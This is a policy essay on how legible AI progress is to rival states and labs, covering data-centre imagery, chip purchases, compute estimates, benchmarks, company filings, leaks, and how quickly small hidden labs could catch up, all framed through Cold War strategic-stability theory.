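# How the visibility of AI research progress affects strategic stability when small or secretive labs can advance quickly

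## What observers need to see, and why it matters for stability

In March 2026 the public learned of Claude Mythos, a new model from the American AI company Anthropic, because the company had misconfigured the system behind its website. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, were open to anyone who searched for them. A few selected customers were already trying out the model.

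Outsiders know about AI research mostly because companies publish papers, release models and file documents with regulators, because data centres are hard to hide, and because staff talk. Legibility is how accurately and how soon an outsider can tell from such evidence what a developer has achieved and how fast it is moving. The most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not, are called the frontier. Before a release, only the developer and the people it gives access to know exactly where the frontier lies.

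The visibility of AI progress matters for peace between states because governments act on what they believe about each other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) debates how a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or beats people across a wide range of important tasks, would affect relations between the United States and China. Karl Mueller, a contributor, argues that for deterrence the real rate of progress matters less than what leaders believe and expect about it. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough may act just as rashly as one that is right.

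### Inputs, methods, level and intentions

An observer can know a lot about a developer and still lack the information it needs. It may know the developer's inputs, which are chips, staff and money. Chip input is often measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The observer may know the method (how the developer obtained a result) or the level (how capable the resulting system is). It may also know, or think it knows, what the developer and the state behind it intend to do.

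The Mythos drafts revealed the level of capability Anthropic claimed for its new model. In them, Anthropic placed the model in a new tier above Opus, until then its most powerful line, and claimed much higher scores than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Apart from a hint that the new model was larger, Nolan reports nothing about how Anthropic achieved the improvement, and the company told Fortune (2026) that the files did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure. The only evidence the drafts gave for the model's capability was Anthropic's own claims, in copy written for a product launch.

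Days later, Anthropic also accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Such code shows how engineers built the software around a model, but observers still have to test the model to find out how good it is.

Inputs such as training compute are no better a guide to what a model can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) also carried a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining, the first large stage of training, on a model codenamed Spud. Outsiders could infer that OpenAI had used a lot of training compute, but their evidence of the model's capability was a remark its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made inside the company, that the model could "really accelerate the economy". Developers also differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little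 training compute they need for a given capability, so two laboratories with the same chips can produce models of different capability.

Intentions are the hardest thing to infer from other evidence. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage, and then use the technology better than the Americans do. Even if American analysts knew the chips, methods and test scores of every Chinese laboratory, they could not tell from these alone whether China was following that plan or trying to win outright.

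### Who is looking

How visible AI research progress is depends on who is looking. Rival laboratories know what to look for because they run similar experiments. From a test score or a passing sentence in a paper, they can learn which line of work is producing results, where a lay reader would notice nothing.

Brundage thinks that the leading AI companies could not yet stop a capable foreign government from stealing their work. If he is right, a foreign government could know more about a company's methods than the public in the company's own country does. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) cites a precedent from Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

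The developer's own government can question the company and pass laws that require it to answer. It may still know less than a foreigner would assume, because private firms lead most of the advanced work and, as Kreps observes, their timelines and incentives can differ from the state's. The public sees the least, with access only to released models, published papers and what journalists uncover.

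A project can be hidden from voters but visible to a hostile intelligence service, or well known to three competing laboratories but unknown to every defence ministry. The risk of attack depends most on what the rival state sees. The pace of the race probably depends at least as much on what rival laboratories see as on what the rival state does.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a Cold War idea, and *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) traces its history. In the foreword, Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the idea, recalls that the word "stability" came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance.

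Cold War analysts worried about surprise attack. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, an American research organisation, led a study of the bases American bombers would use in war. He calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that the United States would move overseas in preparation for war. Bombers that could not survive on the ground had to take off first, so American planners prepared to strike on warning. By the end of the decade analysts had realised that a Soviet planner with vulnerable bombers would think the same way. In 1958 Schelling wrote that perhaps the main incentive to launch a surprise attack was "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Two equal arsenals are unstable if whichever side fires first can disarm the other, and stable if neither can.

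Gerson adds that American strategists had little, if any, evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons. They assumed that Soviet leaders would reason as American leaders did.

In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) defines crisis stability as the absence of any real or perceived incentive for either side to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. He defines arms-race stability as the absence of any real or perceived incentive to enlarge or improve an arsenal out of fear that the opponent would gain by striking first in a later crisis. Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened government can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move existing missiles within months, or spend years building new ones.

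Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why the fear arises even between states that want nothing from each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. People caught in the dilemma can overlook the option of restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built one, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

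The severity of the security dilemma depends on what a state would lose if it held back while its rival pressed on. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, but one that could not has to react to ambiguous signs. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would mean almost certain catastrophe. Because they disagreed about the consequences of falling behind, better intelligence on the Soviet programme would not have settled the debate.

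### What carries over to AI

For AI, strategic stability means that no rival has strong reason to attack first (crisis stability) or to speed up out of fear of falling behind (arms-race stability). Arms-race stability, which plays out more slowly, applies to AI in much the same way as to nuclear weapons, because laboratories and governments can alarm each other by investing, just as navies did.

The fast half changes more. A nuclear attacker hopes to destroy weapons that might otherwise hit it within the hour, whereas a data centre poses no such immediate threat. Mueller thinks the most relevant danger is preventive attack, in which a state tries to halt a rival's progress before it leads to overwhelming power. The state could use missiles, cyberattack, sabotage or assassination. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter a rush for dominance. A preventive attacker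 has more time to think than a bomber commander had, which should be calming, but its decision depends on a forecast of where the rival will be in a year or two, and that forecast depends on how legible the rival's progress is.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists critics' objections to the comparison. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state actors play a large part in developing it. They also point to disagreement about how dangerous AI is and to its fast, uncertain course. Hatz still defends the comparison because nuclear concepts help describe exactly where the two cases differ. That seems right about the concepts, but the comparison holds much less well for Cold War monitoring tools, which worked by counting physical objects. Kreps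 notes that nuclear systems were visible and countable, whereas a developer can copy code, conceal it or disclose it selectively. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, add that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. An inspector checking the military side would therefore have to look into a country's economic secrets as well.

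Private developers also complicate the word "rival". A company can set off alarm abroad by a competitive misstep that no government ordered.

How much this matters again depends on how much a state loses by reaching AGI second. James Fearon, in the same volume, argues that AGI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, so a nuclear power with well-protected forces could come second without being conquered or easily coerced. If leaders believed him, poor legibility would do limited harm, because they could wait and see. But Mueller emphasizes the role of belief, and leaders may act as if Fearon were wrong about AGI even if he is right.

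### Two opposed intuitions

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. He expected this arrangement, which became known as Open Skies, to reduce the danger of surprise attack. The Soviet government refused, arguing among other things, as Gerson recounts, that either side might use the information to prepare such an attack, which would increase fear and suspicion. The Soviets had other motives for refusing, but the argument had merit, because photographs that show bombers on the ground also reveal where to strike them.

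The same disagreement now appears in writing on AI. One intuition is that secrecy leads states to plan for the worst because they cannot tell what a rival has. Kreps concludes that the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She would prefer quick progress under moderate transparency, in which governments and competing firms can observe test results and the scale of training while architectures and training data stay private.

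Her historical evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers coincided with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Cuba fits her argument less well than the others. On Acton's account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles there partly because accurate information had frightened him. Early in 1962, he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer.

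The other intuition is that openness intensifies a race. Observers who see the level of a rival's progress may learn that the race is close or that they are losing, and those who see the method can copy it. Hatz cites formal work on technology races in which closely matched competitors pose particular dangers. Brundage believes that competition is already making companies less careful. They now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that more mature testing explains part of the change. If the rest comes from rivalry, a clearer view of a close rival could make companies even less careful. Kreps herself concedes that a state that discloses while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage.

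Jervis argues that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning, though even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later. Visibility into AI research should therefore ease tensions between two governments that would both prefer restraint, but a government set on winning will use whatever it sees to choose targets or copy its rival's work.

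Secrecy is not always an available alternative, either. If spies get in as they did at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, a secretive developer will hide its work from cautious outsiders and its own public, but not from its most determined rival.

### Why small and unpublished laboratories sharpen the question

The transparency that Kreps has in mind relies on published evaluations, disclosures about models, and the footprint that large-scale computing leaves in hardware and energy use. A small laboratory that publishes nothing may give observers none of this evidence, because the footprint stands out only when a laboratory is big.

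Proposals that treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, have the same problem. Hatz finds several such proposals, which make sense as long as dangerous capability requires a conspicuous quantity of chips. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, but the training compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms become more efficient. A capability that once required a very visible data centre may later be within reach of a project that nobody is watching.

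The possibility that a small hidden laboratory could reach the frontier does harm even where no such laboratory exists. A government can relax when satellite images show that its rival has few giant data centres, but only if it is confident that frontier AI requires them. Once it suspects that a small laboratory would be enough, the images are weak evidence that the rival is behind, and there is no natural limit to its worst-case planning.

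However, Brundage expects that states slightly behind the United States will be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI systems. The same limit should apply to a small laboratory, which might match the capabilities of frontier systems but lack the chips to run thousands of copies. That makes it unlikely to gain sudden economic or military dominance. The limit is less reassuring about harms that need only a few copies, such as a cyberattack.

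Reassuring a rival is also harder when laboratories don't publish their work. Eisenhower could offer Moscow the blueprints of the American armed forces because he had them. A president who doesn't know what a laboratory in his own country has achieved can't show it to a rival or honestly promise that there is nothing to hide.

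## Reading the traces that AI research leaves

### Data centres

The chips in a data centre large enough to train a frontier model give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses these photographs to estimate the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. It explains its steps in *Methodology* and publishes the estimates in a database, so anyone can rank the sites.

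Researchers first have to find the data centre. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Because diesel generators pollute, the owner normally needs a local air-quality permit, and the application often lists the generators and includes blueprints.

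The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and from that how much power the computers inside can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. They estimate the whole facility's peak power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

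A similar formula gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

One common type of Nvidia server uses about 1.74 times as much power as its chips alone. A site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw one kilowatt each would hold about 57,000 of them. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was acquiring a few months earlier.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time. Errors are larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Experts also disagree about the order in which campuses will reach one gigawatt. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI ranks Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic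 first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a rival laboratory can buy a second estimate that the public does not see.

Data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so observers can see new computing capacity coming well before anyone uses it. It is much harder to see what the owner will use it for. Epoch AI notes that the same site may run experiments, train a model or serve customers. Even the user can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative".

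The database also has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It probably misses many sites below 100 MW, and some of Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. A government that wants to rule out a hidden project should worry more about the missing capacity than about errors in the data on known sites.

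### Chip purchases and training compute

Chip orders can reveal a developer's plans before construction does. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Outsiders learn of such deals from suppliers, lenders and company accounts.

The buyer may not be the user, though. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Orders don't always lead to use, either. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The purpose of a purchase is also easy to misjudge. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts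 watch China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

To learn how much computing went into a particular model, outsiders such as Epoch AI estimate its training compute. If they know the model's size and how much text it learned from, they can multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) and then by six, which is roughly how many operations each parameter requires per token. If they know the hardware instead, they use:

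Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Leaked data allow outsiders to estimate how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. If OpenAI achieved a third of that, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate depends on the leaked figures and the assumed efficiency.

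Without a leak, analysts can still estimate how large a training run a developer had the chips for. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. He thought such a run was unlikely because it would have been irresponsible. Estimates of the largest run at the time by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, differed by a factor of ten.

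Any figure for a closed model from 2026 deserves even more caution. Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts that year, but did not break down its computing capacity by chip type or give it in gigawatts. Anyone estimating a figure for one of its models would have to guess how many chips Anthropic used and for how long.

### Why more compute does not always mean more progress

Even an exact figure for training compute could mislead observers about a model's capability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, in February 2025, but Epoch AI concluded that it had used less pretraining compute.

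According to Transformer, OpenAI and its rivals had found that further training after pretraining, to improve models' reasoning, gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. They were also spending heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods. An observer who judged OpenAI by the size of its pretraining runs would have thought it was going backwards.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a lab because it trains on a large scale. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that algorithms are hard to improve, while spending money is costly but easy.

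Compute still matters. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and a developer with few chips has less room for experiments. Compute is a reasonable guide to who can compete over several years, but not to who is ahead this month. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that governments also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, none of which satellites can photograph. It cites the surprise that the Chinese company DeepSeek caused in January 2025.

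### Papers and people

A research paper can reveal a method in enough detail for a rival to copy it, but it appears after the result because the researchers have to finish the experiments, write them up and get permission to publish. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, shorten this delay but do not remove it. Companies also choose what to publish, and they have become more secretive about their most valuable methods. A team that stops publishing on a subject may have made a breakthrough or given up.

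Job advertisements can show what a company intends to work on before it has any results. Former employees can reveal more, because they know what their colleagues believed. In the debate over GPT-5, OpenAI's former chief research officer, Bob McGrew, wrote publicly that pretraining was not dead, and Rohan Pandey, a former researcher there, argued that building enough computing capacity simply took time. Such remarks help an outsider judge the direction of research, but they are weak evidence of what a laboratory has achieved. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality agreements or shares in the company may affect what they are willing to reveal.

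### Released products and benchmark scores

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from chips or gossip. They usually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. The results apply only to the version they can use. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but it offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Developers may also have better models that they have not released.

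Released models have become harder to measure. A benchmark stops being useful when the best models solve nearly all of it, because two models that both score 98 per cent may differ greatly on harder work. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent at launch in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

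METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reached a similar limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was "at least 16 hours". If a later model's time horizon were three times as long, METR could not reliably measure the increase with the same tasks.

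Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its problems and manages what it remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The lower score is better for comparing developers because they all face the same conditions, but the higher one may be closer to what OpenAI can do with the model in practice. A foreign government that saw only one score could easily misjudge how far ahead OpenAI was.

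Benchmark saturation matters for strategic stability because it hides both the level and the speed of progress. When every leading model scores near the top of a benchmark, a rival cannot tell whether its competitor has slowed down or made another large advance.

### Company filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with detailed accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

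The filing did reveal more about research spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. After allowing up to $640 million for free use of Claude, Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion was left for training, research and the company's own use of its models, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. Outsiders can conclude that Anthropic's research spending grew about fivefold, but they cannot tell how much went to one large training run, thousands of small experiments, or employees using Claude to write code.

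The accounts also help check outside estimates. Before Anthropic published a total for its future computing commitments, Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the October filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. On 2 November Anthropic reported $895.4 billion, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that this excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments without fixed amounts. Tom's Hardware had included payments of that kind, so its sum was about a quarter too low. The October filing had mentioned other deals without describing them.

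Anthropic disclosed a forecast about its unreleased models. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company warned in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

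This is important news for a rival because it indicates that Anthropic expects to speed up, but it is hard to use because it includes no test result that outsiders could check. AP (2026) provided some independent support, reporting on 5 November that a monitoring group had found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. If its own staff can be slow to notice an acceleration, quarterly accounts are unlikely to reveal it in time.

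Filings are more trustworthy than advertising because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. They are more reliable on past spending than on forecasts. The same legal pressure encourages companies to warn of anything that might go wrong, so a risk mentioned in a prospectus may not be imminent. Most developers also have no duty to publish such filings. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, and its audited accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts.

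### Leaks and espionage

Leaks can come before any official disclosure, as the Mythos drafts did. On 29 September 2026 Reuters reported from Anthropic's confidential prospectus that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against comparing this figure directly with later totals, because it came from an earlier document and used a different basis. The leak was still valuable, since the public filing four weeks later confirmed a series of Reuters reports, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

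Leaks may be less accurate than they seem, because people remember the ones that a company later confirms, and many are never confirmed. For example, Reuters repeated a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but could not verify it. Insiders may also leak selectively to impress investors or worry a competitor.

A spy inside a laboratory could learn its methods, test results and plans before they became public. According to AI Frontiers, spying is easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with strong counterintelligence. Both countries could also plant false information to make their own progress look slower. Another problem is that a spy who can report how advanced a system is may also be able to steal the method behind it, just as a research paper can reveal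 both.

The table compares what each trace would reveal about a large laboratory and about a private one with fifty employees that rents its computers. The ratings are rough judgements. A cloud provider can see how much computing a small laboratory rents from it, but other outsiders normally cannot.

| Trace | When it arrives | Large laboratory | Fifty people with rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
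| Data centres | A year or more before full use | High for capacity; low for purpose | Almost nothing, because the building belongs to someone else |
| Chip purchases | Often a year or more before delivery | High for capacity; the user may be unclear | Low, except to the cloud provider |
| Training-compute estimates | Usually after release | Low to medium for closed models | Low, unless the laboratory publishes details |
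| Papers and preprints | Weeks or months after the result | Medium for methods, but selective | High if it publishes; otherwise nothing |
| Hiring and departures | Sometimes before results | Medium for research direction | Usually low, though one departing employee may know almost everything |
| Released products and benchmarks | On or after release | High for the released model, but falling as tests saturate | The same if it releases a model; otherwise nothing |
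| Company filings | Weeks or months after the spending | Medium for spending if the company sells shares publicly; low for capability | Nothing |
| Leaks | At any time | Medium, because many people know something | Low, because few people know and few journalists are watching |
| Espionage | Potentially before any release | Potentially high for a capable state; nothing for the public | Potentially high, but only if a state already suspects the laboratory |

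## Estimating how far a small lab can get unnoticed

A laboratory with fifty people and rented computers can work for years without leaving much for outsiders to find. How dangerous that is depends on how good its models could become in that time. It might reach, at low cost, the level the leading companies reached some years earlier. Or it might overtake them, and a group nobody was watching would suddenly have the most capable AI system in the world. There is good evidence that small laboratories can catch up, but the evidence that one could overtake the leaders is much weaker and mostly theoretical.

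If small laboratories can only follow the leading ones, governments can look at today's leading models to see what a hidden project may manage in a few years, and they have time to prepare. They lose that preview if a small laboratory can overtake the leaders.

### The catch-up calculation

Suppose that a capability takes C operations of training compute today, and that better methods divide the requirement by a factor a every year. After t years:

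Compute needed = C ÷ a^t

If training a model with a given capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today and a small laboratory can use only 10^24, the requirement has to fall 500-fold before the laboratory can train such a model. That takes log 500 ÷ log a years, where a is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.

Researchers disagree about a. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) put it at about 3, using models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) used a different method and arrived at about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the estimates and offers a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The highest figures are 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results, and come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine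 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Yearly factor a | Years for a 500-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | 1.5 |

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1,000 chips a month, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 100,000 chips five months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the small run costs about $1.4 million and the large one about $700 million. If each chip draws a kilowatt, the small run's chips and the rest of their servers need less than 2 MW. Epoch AI's satellite database probably misses many sites fifty times that size.

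Falling chip prices also help small labs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017. By 2021, better methods and chips had cut that to $5.

### Why the estimates differ

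Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* separates catch-up from frontier progress. Catch-up is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for anyone worried about a small hidden lab.

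A MIRI analysis directly measured how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each of a series of scores on an average of ten benchmarks, it took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach that score, and fitted a line through them. The method is easy to understand but fragile, because a line often depends on a handful of models. At one score, the line implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year because xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it a week later with far less, although methods had not improved that much in a week. When a reader objected that wastefully trained models were driving the result, the author removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold. His own estimate is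 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. They describe capability as

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To find k they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the three generations gave quite different values of k, and the result could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

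They also left out models that they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger model. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. The savings disappear if one counts the larger model's compute, but a follower doesn't have to supply that. MIRI therefore included distilled models, which seems right for estimating catch-up. Its higher figures suit a laboratory that can download or query a leader's model, while the figures of 3 and 6 are a better guide for one that cannot.

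The 2024 estimate is also low because it covers only pretraining, not the reasoning training that has since brought large gains. But some of recent models' scores may come from training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer.

A more basic worry is that *a* may not be the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with older and newer methods to find out where the gains had come from. The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind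 of network, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The 2024 team had looked for such effects and judged them negligible.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory far below the frontier gains less each year than the headline rates suggest. But their evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and that they extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is also well above the scale for which they calculated the gains up to 2023, so their argument applies more to a group with twenty chips than to one with a thousand.

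For a small laboratory that can learn from other companies' models, a reasonable central guess is that the 500-fold fall would take two to three years. The evidence would also fit a time as short as a year and a half or as long as nine years.

### DeepSeek

The best-known case of catching up is DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released its V3 model with a detailed technical report. DeepSeek (2024) stated that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which were made for the Chinese market, and cost $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining ran on 2,048 chips and took less than two months. On the company's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

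The numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and dividing by the chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, which is normal for good hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.5 million chip-hours from known scaling laws and concluded that DeepSeek's result was consistent with them. DeepSeek still used far fewer chip-hours than Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

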